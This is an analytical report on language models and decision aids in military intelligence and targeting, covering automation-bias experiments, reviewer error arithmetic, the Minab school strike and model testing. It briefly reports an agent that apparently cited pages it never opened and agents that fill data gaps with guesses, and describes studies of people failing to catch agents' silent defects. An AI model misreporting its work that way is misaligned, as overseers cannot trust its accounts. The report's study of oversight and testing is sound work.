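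Horowitz and Kahn use the Patriot air-defence missile to illustrate the harm such errors can do. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. The system's automated tracking and its method for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles had partly failed, but the accidents also involved human errors and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Crews who follow such a practice will let errors through even if they are not personally inclined to trust machines. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about current systems, arguing that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures.

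### Soldiers, officers and analysts

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched in an estimated 8 percent of trials and the comparison group in 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

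The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, with 77 percent accuracy in practice against 52 percent, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may explain the results, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that teaching from differences in who goes to West Point. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

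*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing.

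This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine to a colleague. But how often they approved each adviser's strikes doesn't show how many wrong recommendations they would have caught. A soldier who approved 60 percent of a machine's bad targets and 70 percent of a colleague's would be more reluctant to follow the machine, but would still let most of its errors through. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

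Neither experiment used a language model, but Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested one with 29 German soldiers, most of them master's students in intelligence. Each soldier had 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions using 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Fourteen could use the AI tool, which summarised articles and answered questions with sources, while the other fifteen had only a keyword search. The researchers scored the answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had no AI tool and took nearly four hours on average.

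The soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for those without it. They did clearly better on short factual questions, such as how many people the gas had injured. On questions that required an argument from conflicting accounts, the experiment found no significant difference, though with so few soldiers it could have missed a modest one. The soldiers with the tool also gave probability estimates that were closer to the experts' overall, but they were no more confident in them. Nitzl and colleagues did not plant errors in the tool's answers, so the experiment shows what a tool can add when it mostly works but does not test what happens when it is wrong.

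There is less evidence on whether analysts catch deliberate deception. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. It found only one directly relevant test, in which ten expert reviewers judged fabricated reports on cyber threats genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Ten people are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that expertise is enough to catch fabrications.

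Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, with some human control and under international oversight. These preferences are sensible, but officers may act differently when given a ranked target list. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative. The article does not include an experiment on analysts to test this.

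Analysts and targeting staff also work in teams, and a tool can change how a team behaves. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews got wrong cues from an automated aid and others used a paper checklist. Crews with the aid followed the wrong cues more often and talked less with one another before deciding. If the same happened in a targeting cell, a second reviewer would add less protection than the number of staff suggests.

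### What civilians do with language models

The most detailed findings on language models come from research on civilians. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, gave people reasoning puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong first answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), accuracy among people who consulted the chatbot was 25 percentage points above the unaided baseline when the chatbot was right and 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong.

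On those figures, a chatbot would improve people's average as long as it was right more than about 38 percent of the time. People can therefore be right that a tool helps them overall and still accept many of its errors. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave also report that using the chatbot raised people's confidence, even after errors. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy when the researchers paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback. People who trusted AI more, and those who enjoyed hard thinking less, accepted the wrong answers more often.

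*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) also found both benefit and harm. Participants first got 45.7 percent of questions right on their own, then 57.5 percent after reading a model's analysis. Yet all but one of the models tested led a non-trivial number of people to abandon correct answers. Some changed their minds because the analysis stressed one striking detail or made one bad outcome seem vivid. A warehouse summary could have this effect without saying anything false if it opened with long crates arriving at night.

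People may also check the output and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers recorded where 36 people looked and what they did while supervising an AI agent on programming tasks. Some of the agent's work contained silent defects, which caused no visible failure. Participants who missed them were often highly confident. They had run generic checks that could not reveal the defect, or had seen evidence of it and misread it. An analyst makes a similar mistake if she confirms that a cited report exists but doesn't check whether it supports the claim.

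The effort needed to correct a recommendation also affects whether people accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A targeting screen that lets analysts accept a label with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would create the same incentive.

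How far these results apply to analysts depends mainly on whether they can judge the answer independently. In the easier aircraft rounds, anyone could compare the wings with a guide, and even civilians usually resisted wrong advice. In an experiment on obscure factual questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people agreed with 68 to 83 percent of wrong answers. An analyst who has covered one port for ten years is closer to the aircraft case, until a crisis moves her to a country she has never studied and she has little more to check an answer against than the people facing obscure questions did. That is also when she is most tempted to use the tool.

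Other differences between civilians and analysts could make analysts either less or more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Analysts have training, colleagues who review their drafts and a reputation to lose, and the Israeli results suggest that high stakes make people more wary of machines. But analysts also use the same tool every day, often under time pressure, and may wait months to learn whether an assessment was right. Short experiments can't capture the effects of these conditions.

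There are also signs of over-reliance outside the laboratory. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to sort 1,339 cases from a public database of AI incidents. All three models classified 147 of the cases, about 11 percent, as involving over-reliance. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so this percentage can't be used to estimate how common over-reliance is.

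### Remedies

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their record is mixed. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people prepared answers that were right half the time, with or without an explanation and links to sources. The last two columns of the table show the joint error calculated from their results, first for a machine that is wrong 10 percent of the time and then for one that is wrong half the time.

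| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Joint error, machine wrong 10% | Joint error, machine wrong 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 33% | 37% | 56% |
| Answer and explanation | 83% | 22% | 28% | 52% |
| Answer and sources | 68% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 77% | 20% | 26% | 49% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Showing sources alone gives the lowest joint error only if the machine is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time. If the machine is more accurate than that, adding the explanation is better. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better machine. The researchers also chose questions that most people get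 wrong, so the error rates are high, but the trade-off between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones is general.

In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap in approvals between the system and human officers. The researchers interpret this as more thoughtful evaluation, but it could also mean that detail makes any recommendation more persuasive, as it did in Kim and colleagues' study. In *From Text to Trust*, analysis written by a language model did not significantly change over-reliance or under-reliance. Explanations may be most useful when they are flawed, since Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Software could highlight such contradictions.

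Displaying a model's confidence doesn't reliably keep people from accepting its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had several kinds of AI help with unassisted raters. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments had less than half the unassisted raters' odds of answering correctly. Raters who also saw its confidence still had only slightly more than half those odds. When the help contained no judgments, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. An analyst's tool could therefore show her the relevant passages and withhold its conclusion until she has written her own.

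Writing down a judgment before seeing the machine's also leaves a record of what the advice changed. It is only a partial remedy, since participants in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* answered first and some still gave up correct answers. That experiment had no comparison group that saw the analysis immediately, so it can't show how much answering first helped. In intelligence work, the practice would also use up much of the time the tool saves, so it is more realistic for key judgments than for every sentence.

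Software that makes people wait before they can accept an output is cheaper to build. But Shaw and Nave found that people followed wrong answers even without time pressure, so a delay alone is unlikely to prevent this. A 30-second delay on each of 40 claims would take 20 minutes, long enough for the analyst to check six or seven claims properly.

Prompts that tell people to think harder can make their judgments less accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts in AI-assisted writing. People asked to examine assumptions judged the AI's responses less accurately than people who got no prompt, while those who considered "what if" questions did best. Several of the differences in over-reliance were not statistically significant, so the ranking is only weak evidence that a prompt's wording matters.

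*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long log of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for choosing between displays for tools such as Agent Network.

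The West Point results offer some support for training, though nobody has yet isolated its effect. The nine-country experiment suggests that training should go beyond an introduction, and practice at finding real errors in an agency's own material seems more promising than general lessons about AI. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official said the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

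An agency could plant errors in summaries to give analysts practice at catching them and to measure how well they do. Airport security services already test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The agency could insert a false statement into some summaries, record whether the analyst catches it, and remove it before anyone acts on it. If the planted errors resembled real ones, this would give the agency its own value for d, the share of errors caught.

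An office would need to plant many errors to measure how often its analysts catch them. If they catch 6 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 21 and 40 percent. Planted errors might also keep analysts alert, since the review that Kahn and colleagues cite found less automation bias when a machine's accuracy varied. But analysts could also become suspicious of everything and start to reject correct outputs.

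### What distrust costs

Wrongful rejections matter more than they seem to when most outputs are correct, as at the familiar port, where the machine is wrong only 10 percent of the time. Training that raises the analyst's catch rate there from 30 to 40 percent of errors lowers the joint error by 1 percentage point. But if the training also doubles her wrongful rejections from 2 to 4 percent of correct outputs, the extra rejections add 1.8 points and she ends up worse off. If she caught 30 percent of errors but rejected 10 percent of correct outputs, the joint error would reach 16 percent, and she would do slightly better without the tool.

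Wrongly distrusting a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment. Distrust is therefore not always the cautious choice. A tool may correctly identify a building as a missile store or as a school, and ignoring it in the second case could kill children.

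Kahn and colleagues also report that participants in their experiment rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they didn't switch to it, and wrote that they had included only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Yet they report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). Many of those cadets may have been right from the start, with no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have kept an answer out of confidence in themselves.

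Under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias in both policy and research. Kahn and colleagues suggest this is partly because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A commander who trusts a machine's warning about missiles and hits a pipe store will face an inquiry, but one who ignores a correct warning may never have to explain why, especially if nobody recorded it.

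The formula weights the two mistakes equally, but they are rarely equally bad. If a wrong strike would kill a dozen workers and a missed missile store could be struck next week, a commander should be willing to reject many correct recommendations to catch one more wrong one. Rejecting a correct recommendation is worse if the missiles could be fired tonight. No single level of trust is right for every use of a tool, so an agency has to decide for each use which mistake is worse.

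Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried testing encourages both too much trust and too little. People tend to defer to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates, while operators learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. Giving staff measured error rates for the kind of task they are doing may help with both problems. The West Point cadets adjusted their trust even when they had only a one-line description of how well tested their adviser was.

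## What a commander can check before approving a target

A commander who approves a strike rarely has time to read the intelligence behind it, so he sees a summary of a file that his staff, and perhaps a language model, have prepared. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story, a three-star general or admiral usually approves targets in US operations, or someone more senior does if the target is sensitive. What the commander can check depends on the questions the law requires him to answer, the evidence in the file and the time he has for each target.

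### Six questions and their legal basis

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that under the law of armed conflict's rule of distinction, a force may attack only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Its use ten years ago is therefore not enough to make it a military objective. If the attacker is in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, it must presume that the place is civilian.

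Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or approve an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. These rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security describes the rules as customary law.

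Together, the rules give an approver six questions to ask. The third column has invented examples of what a model might write about the warehouse at the port.

| Question | Rule | Line in the file | What the approver can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the right building? | Distinction | "Warehouse, port road", with coordinates | A recent image with the coordinates marked on it |
| Does the enemy use it now? | Distinction | "Stores missiles" | The date and origin of each report |
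| Are civilians there now? | Proportionality, precautions | "No civilian activity reported" | When someone last looked, and at what time of day |
| Does it have special protection? | Distinction | "Not on the no-strike list" | The date of that entry and a search of public sources |
| How many civilians would the strike harm? | Proportionality | "Expected harm: low" | The number of people the estimate assumes are inside |
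| Is there a less harmful way? | Precautions | Three ranked options | Other weapons, other hours, or waiting |

"No civilian activity reported" could mean that an analyst watched the site for a week and saw no civilians, or that nobody looked. A model that finds no reports of civilian activity can accurately write this in either case. The commander can tell the difference only if the file records what search was done as well as its result.

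The answers also depend on one another, so a single wrong label may make all five falsely reassuring. If the file wrongly describes a school as a barracks, the estimate of harm will leave out the children, and the planners will see no reason to strike at night.

US practice accepts an attack as lawful if the commander reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful. A commander can sincerely believe a confident summary, but that belief is harder to call reasonable if the screen also shows a warning that the intelligence is out of date. A useful file would therefore give, next to each answer, the date of the newest evidence, the number of independent sources behind the answer and any unresolved objections, all of which the commander could read in a minute.

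### How much time each target gets

Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, which they put at more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, an average of 342 a day. The number of strikes can exceed the number of targets because a force may strike one target several times. Israel reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by March 11.

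The word "generate" may overstate what the model did. The Washington Post's sources said Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The United States had also been developing targets in Iran for decades, so many of the thousand targets probably came from existing lists.

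Someone still had to check the proposed targets. The number of reviewers is not public, but if a command had 20, each working one 12-hour shift a day, they would have a total of 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, a day.

| Targets per day | Time per target, one reviewer each | Time per reviewer, three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
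| 5,000, the rate an unnamed official has claimed for Maven | 2.9 minutes | 1 minute |

At three minutes per claim, 14.4 minutes is enough to check four claims in a target's file. Giving each of the 1,000 targets a full hour would take 84 reviewers working a 12-hour day. One general who approved all the targets in the same 12 hours, without a break, would have 43 seconds for each, but in practice he approves a list and trusts his staff.

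Much of the work can happen before a war begins. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Two thousand hours would allow two hours for each of 1,000 targets. But early work goes out of date, and three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked before the campaign.

Reviewers can also spend more time on some targets than on others. If 900 of the 1,000 targets look simple and get five minutes each, the other 100 can get 99 minutes each. This is sensible as long as the targets that look simple are simple. A fixed building that the database lists as part of a naval base would almost certainly get five minutes.

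### Why extra approvals may add little

Adding reviewers may catch few additional errors if they all read the same faulty summary, though officials often cite the number of reviewers to defend the targeting process. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the summary leads them all to miss the same errors, the three reviews together can still miss 20 percent.

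Most cases probably fall in between. The next table assumes that the shared file hides some errors from every reviewer and that reviewers miss the remaining errors independently. Each reviewer alone still misses 20 percent of all errors. The last column shows the result for 1,000 targets, 20 of which are wrong.

| Errors the shared file hides from everyone | Errors all three reviewers miss | Wrong targets approved |
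|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 5.4% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 2 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 |

In the third row, adding reviewers beyond the third would leave the result at about 10 percent, because nobody can find those errors in the file. The command would do better to give each reviewer different evidence. One could read the original reports while another searched public maps and websites. An imagery analyst could look at the newest picture without the label and write down what the building appears to be.

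The same weakness existed before language models. In 1999, the CIA used old maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during morning lessons. Just Security estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International USA gives a lower toll of 156, including 120 children.

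Accounts differ on the order of events. According to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. But a father told the Post that he had already been called to the school and was waiting at the door when a missile struck, and that two more blasts followed within about ten seconds. Someone might have been able to look at the damage and stop the remaining missiles if minutes passed between strikes, but not if only seconds did.

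The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that answers to its supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were now blue and pink. A CNN report published by KEYT describes an image from December 2025 in which dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard. The school also had a website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published by The Business Standard.

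In March, people briefed on the US military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which still labelled the school as a military target. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the inquiry had not yet established why nobody did.

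Later reports describe several chances to catch the error.

| Chance to catch the error | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site looked like a school | The note went into a tool with no connection to the target database | Press reports on the investigation |
| Analysts reviewed the site several more times | Nobody updated the database | Press reports on the investigation |
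| The targeting software warned that the intelligence was old | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| Agencies could vet the target | It is unclear whether they did | Unconfirmed |
| Reviewers could compare old and new images in the last two days | It is unclear whether anyone asked for this | Unconfirmed |

The first two rows also appear in a letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), but the senators were repeating press reports and had not seen the investigation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times story, adds that the main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The article also quotes a former senior intelligence official as saying that skipping vetting on the first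 day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Old imagery alone can't explain the mistake, and the label in the database was even older. The imagery used for the target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence and separate entrance had been there for about three years, and the analyst had seen enough to suspect the site was a school.

The reported warnings matter most for the commander's own role, because a target is supposed to come off the list if its intelligence is older than the command's limit. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's report that the software used to develop targets included alerts about old intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If that is right,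 the approvers could have known to stop and ask without opening any intelligence reports.

### What part AI played in Minab

Central Command used Maven and a language model in the campaign, but it is unconfirmed whether Maven suggested or ranked the school, or whether a language model summarised its file. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In one early account, the building was on an approved list as a factory. In another, the intended target may have been a nearby arms depot.

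In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said the naval compound had probably been on a target list that people had built over many years. He concluded that it was wrong to blame AI, but he wrote in March, before the reports of the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings.

Just Security raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool took in the DIA's old label without checking it. The error would then have a human origin, but the software may have made it look like the result of fresh analysis. An officer who sees a ranked target with precise coordinates could easily assume that someone has checked it recently. The speed of the campaign might also have contributed, if commanders bypassed the warnings to keep up with it. No public evidence supports either possibility so far.

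The legal consequences don't depend much on which account is right. In Just Security's analysis, the failure to verify the target breached the rule on precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. A war crime normally requires intent, which a database error does not show. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because it can rest on negligence. Its analysis came before the reports of bypassed warnings. A warning that data are old would make a claim of reasonable belief harder to defend, even if it did not identify the building as a school.

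The military's findings may settle some of these questions. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. His sources said that the DIA normally does a full review of the intelligence after a notable strike, but that nobody had ordered one by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until at least November 3. Whether the Pentagon has since published them is unconfirmed.

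### Whether AI reduces harm to civilians

Defenders of AI in targeting see the Minab strike as a reason to use more of it. Albergotti argues that software can take in far more information than human analysts, and that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images might have prevented the strike. Even Iranian business listings included the school. Some targeting experts propose automatically comparing the target list with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

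Such a check could take little staff time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed buildings are now schools, and a program finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. Reviewers would have about 59 warnings to check. At half an hour each, this would take just under 30 of the 240 staff hours in the earlier example. If the reviewers recognised every school they looked at, one school would remain on the list instead of ten.

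Warnings also help only if people act on them. At Minab, an analyst had reportedly noticed the school and software had reportedly warned that the data were old, yet the strike went ahead. Another source of warnings would have helped only if someone had to resolve them before approval. The software could enforce this by holding back a target from the commander until a named person had answered each warning. In an emergency, the commander could override the block and record his reason.

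Critics expect approval to become a formality as target lists grow. Lawfare points out that bad data lead to bad results, and that AI lets a force act on them with unprecedented speed and scale. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". A command can also buy software faster than it can train reviewers. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

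The two sides may be talking about different quantities, harm per strike and total harm. Suppose AI halves the civilian harm from an average strike but allows a force to carry out three times as many strikes. Defenders could correctly say that the average strike is safer, but total harm would rise by half. They might answer that a faster campaign ends sooner. If so, the fair comparison is the total harm each method causes for the same military result.

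For Minab, the targeting software's logs could show whether Maven imported the old label, whether any tool flagged the building, who dismissed any warnings, and how long each reviewer spent on the file. If no model was involved in the targeting, we can learn little from the case about the harm AI does, but it would still show what an automatic check might have prevented.

Researchers could test the defenders' main claim directly. They could mix old target files for buildings that have since become schools or clinics with files for real military sites, then have one group of reviewers assess them with the tools and another without. They would count how many civilian buildings each group approved and how many valid targets it rejected. The reviewers would need to work at wartime speed, because people can identify a school when they have plenty of time.

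A commander who approves 99 percent of targets may be getting excellent files or may not be reading them. Deliberately putting errors in some files would show which is true, and could also test the analysts. The review works if the commander's reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, and is a formality if they catch only two.

Comparing civilian deaths before and after a force adopts AI is harder because other things change too. ProPublica describes an ambitious Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, drawing on the recollections of a former targeting specialist who advised it until about a year before the strike. Amnesty International USA says the government has since cut and defunded the offices that do this work. Deaths could therefore rise even if the software improved. To measure the software's effect, researchers would need a record of which targets it helped to select, and civilian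 deaths counted the same way for every strike.

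## How the models are tested before and during use

An agency can plant errors in its own files to learn how well its staff catch them, but it also needs to know how often the model makes errors, ideally before anyone depends on it. The Pentagon calls this work test and evaluation, which means measuring whether a system does what its users need, before they receive it and while they use it.

### The model, the system and the person

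In a model test, evaluators put questions to the language model alone and score its answers. A system test also covers everything the agency has built around the model, such as the document store, the search function and the standing instructions. In a test of people, analysts use the whole system with a realistic workload and a deadline, and evaluators score their decisions. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), divides the work in nearly the same way and adds operational testing, in which a unit performs representative missions against realistic adversaries.

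A model's high test score is weak evidence that the people using it will decide well. Suppose a model answers 98 percent of questions about the port correctly when it has the right reports, but the search finds the decisive report only 80 percent of the time, and the model is always wrong without that report. The system then answers wrongly 21.6 percent of the time. As in the earlier example, the analyst catches 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 2 percent of correct ones.

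| Case | System wrong | Final answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| New model makes half as many errors | 20.8% | 16.1% |
| Search finds the decisive report 90% of the time | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Original tool, but a rushed analyst catches only 10% of errors | 21.6% | 21.0% |

The better model hardly helps, because most of the errors come from the search. A test of the model alone would show the model's error rate falling by half, but would not measure the effect of the deadline.

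The disaster reports Kumar studied show the same gap between model and system. Between 85 and 90 percent of the figures in the machine-written reports also appeared in the social media posts the models drew on. But the reports lacked most official figures because few of them were in the posts, and testing another model on the same posts could not have fixed that.

Kumar also compared three common automatic scores with how completely the reports covered the expected topics. A score based on shared wording with human reports was uninformative, and a score based on similar meaning was lower for more complete reports. Ratings by a general-purpose model rose with completeness for some disasters and fell with it for others. An agency that chose its tool by any of these scores could choose the wrong one.

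The tasks in a test matter as much as the scoring. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that analysts' work rarely takes the form of multiple-choice questions. Their expert-annotated test follows the work of cyber threat analysts, who sort incoming material, search further and draft a report. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), analysts compared machine summaries with their sources and noticed one that had changed "likely" to "very likely", which a multiple-choice test would not reveal.

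Agents need tests of their steps as well as their answers, because an agent can skip the reading and still produce a plausible assessment. GPT-5.6 Luna may have done this when it opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited. A tester could put the pipe merchant's record in a file, ask about the warehouse, and check the log to see whether the agent opened the record. The tester could also make a needed database unavailable and see whether the agent reports the gap, as it should, or fills it with a guess.

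### Fabrication and the HalluLens figures

Kane and Chaudhry warn that frontier models make up answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and that they describe things that do not exist in up to 94 percent of cases when asked about them. These figures are dated because they come from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier. The 85 and 94 percent figures belong to two small models that were not at the frontier even then.

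The design is still worth copying. For each run, software wrote 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, so that no model could have memorised the test. The models had to answer from memory, and Bang and colleagues counted refusals separately from errors. Their percentages give these results per 1,000 questions for two of the larger models:

| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 526 | 433 |
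| Llama 3.1 405B | 568 | 316 | 116 |

GPT-4o gave more right answers than Llama, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Llama is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers probably do that much harm when a claim may end up in a target file, but probably not when an analyst only wants ideas for where to search. An agency has to make this choice itself, and a single accuracy score would not show the tradeoff.

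Models did far better when they had a text to summarise. Bang and colleagues cite a public leaderboard from December 2024 on which many leading models introduced unsupported statements in fewer than 5 percent of news summaries, with GPT-4o at 1.5 percent. A tool that answers only from retrieved reports is closer to this test than to the memory test. But intelligence files often contain contradictions, which are rare within a single news article. In another test they review, models often gave confident wrong answers when the texts they were given lacked the right one.

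HalluLens also includes questions about species, medicines and shops that do not exist. An intelligence agency could similarly ask a tool about the equipment of an invented missile brigade and see whether the tool describes it. For 2026 models, the tests of citations and selective summaries described earlier are a better guide than these scores.

### Tests on military questions

Few public tests use military material, and none of those described here uses real intelligence reports. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe a small model that their company adapted for military use on computers without a network connection. Their four sets of questions cover infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Three Army officers checked three of the sets, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth without AI help. The company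 keeps the questions hidden, which prevents other developers from training on them, and offers audits to US military staff.

The company reports that its model matched or beat GPT-5 in most comparisons, but "matched" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. On the 142 cyber questions, at the medium setting, its model made an estimated 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 percentage points. A test this small could miss a large difference. The company also published only relative error rates, so a buyer can't tell whether both models did well or both did poorly. Knowing what a manual prescribes is also a different skill from judging whether a driver's story is true.

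In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models propose actions that comply with the law of war. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for a course of action. Military lawyers wrote checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers.

| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
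| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
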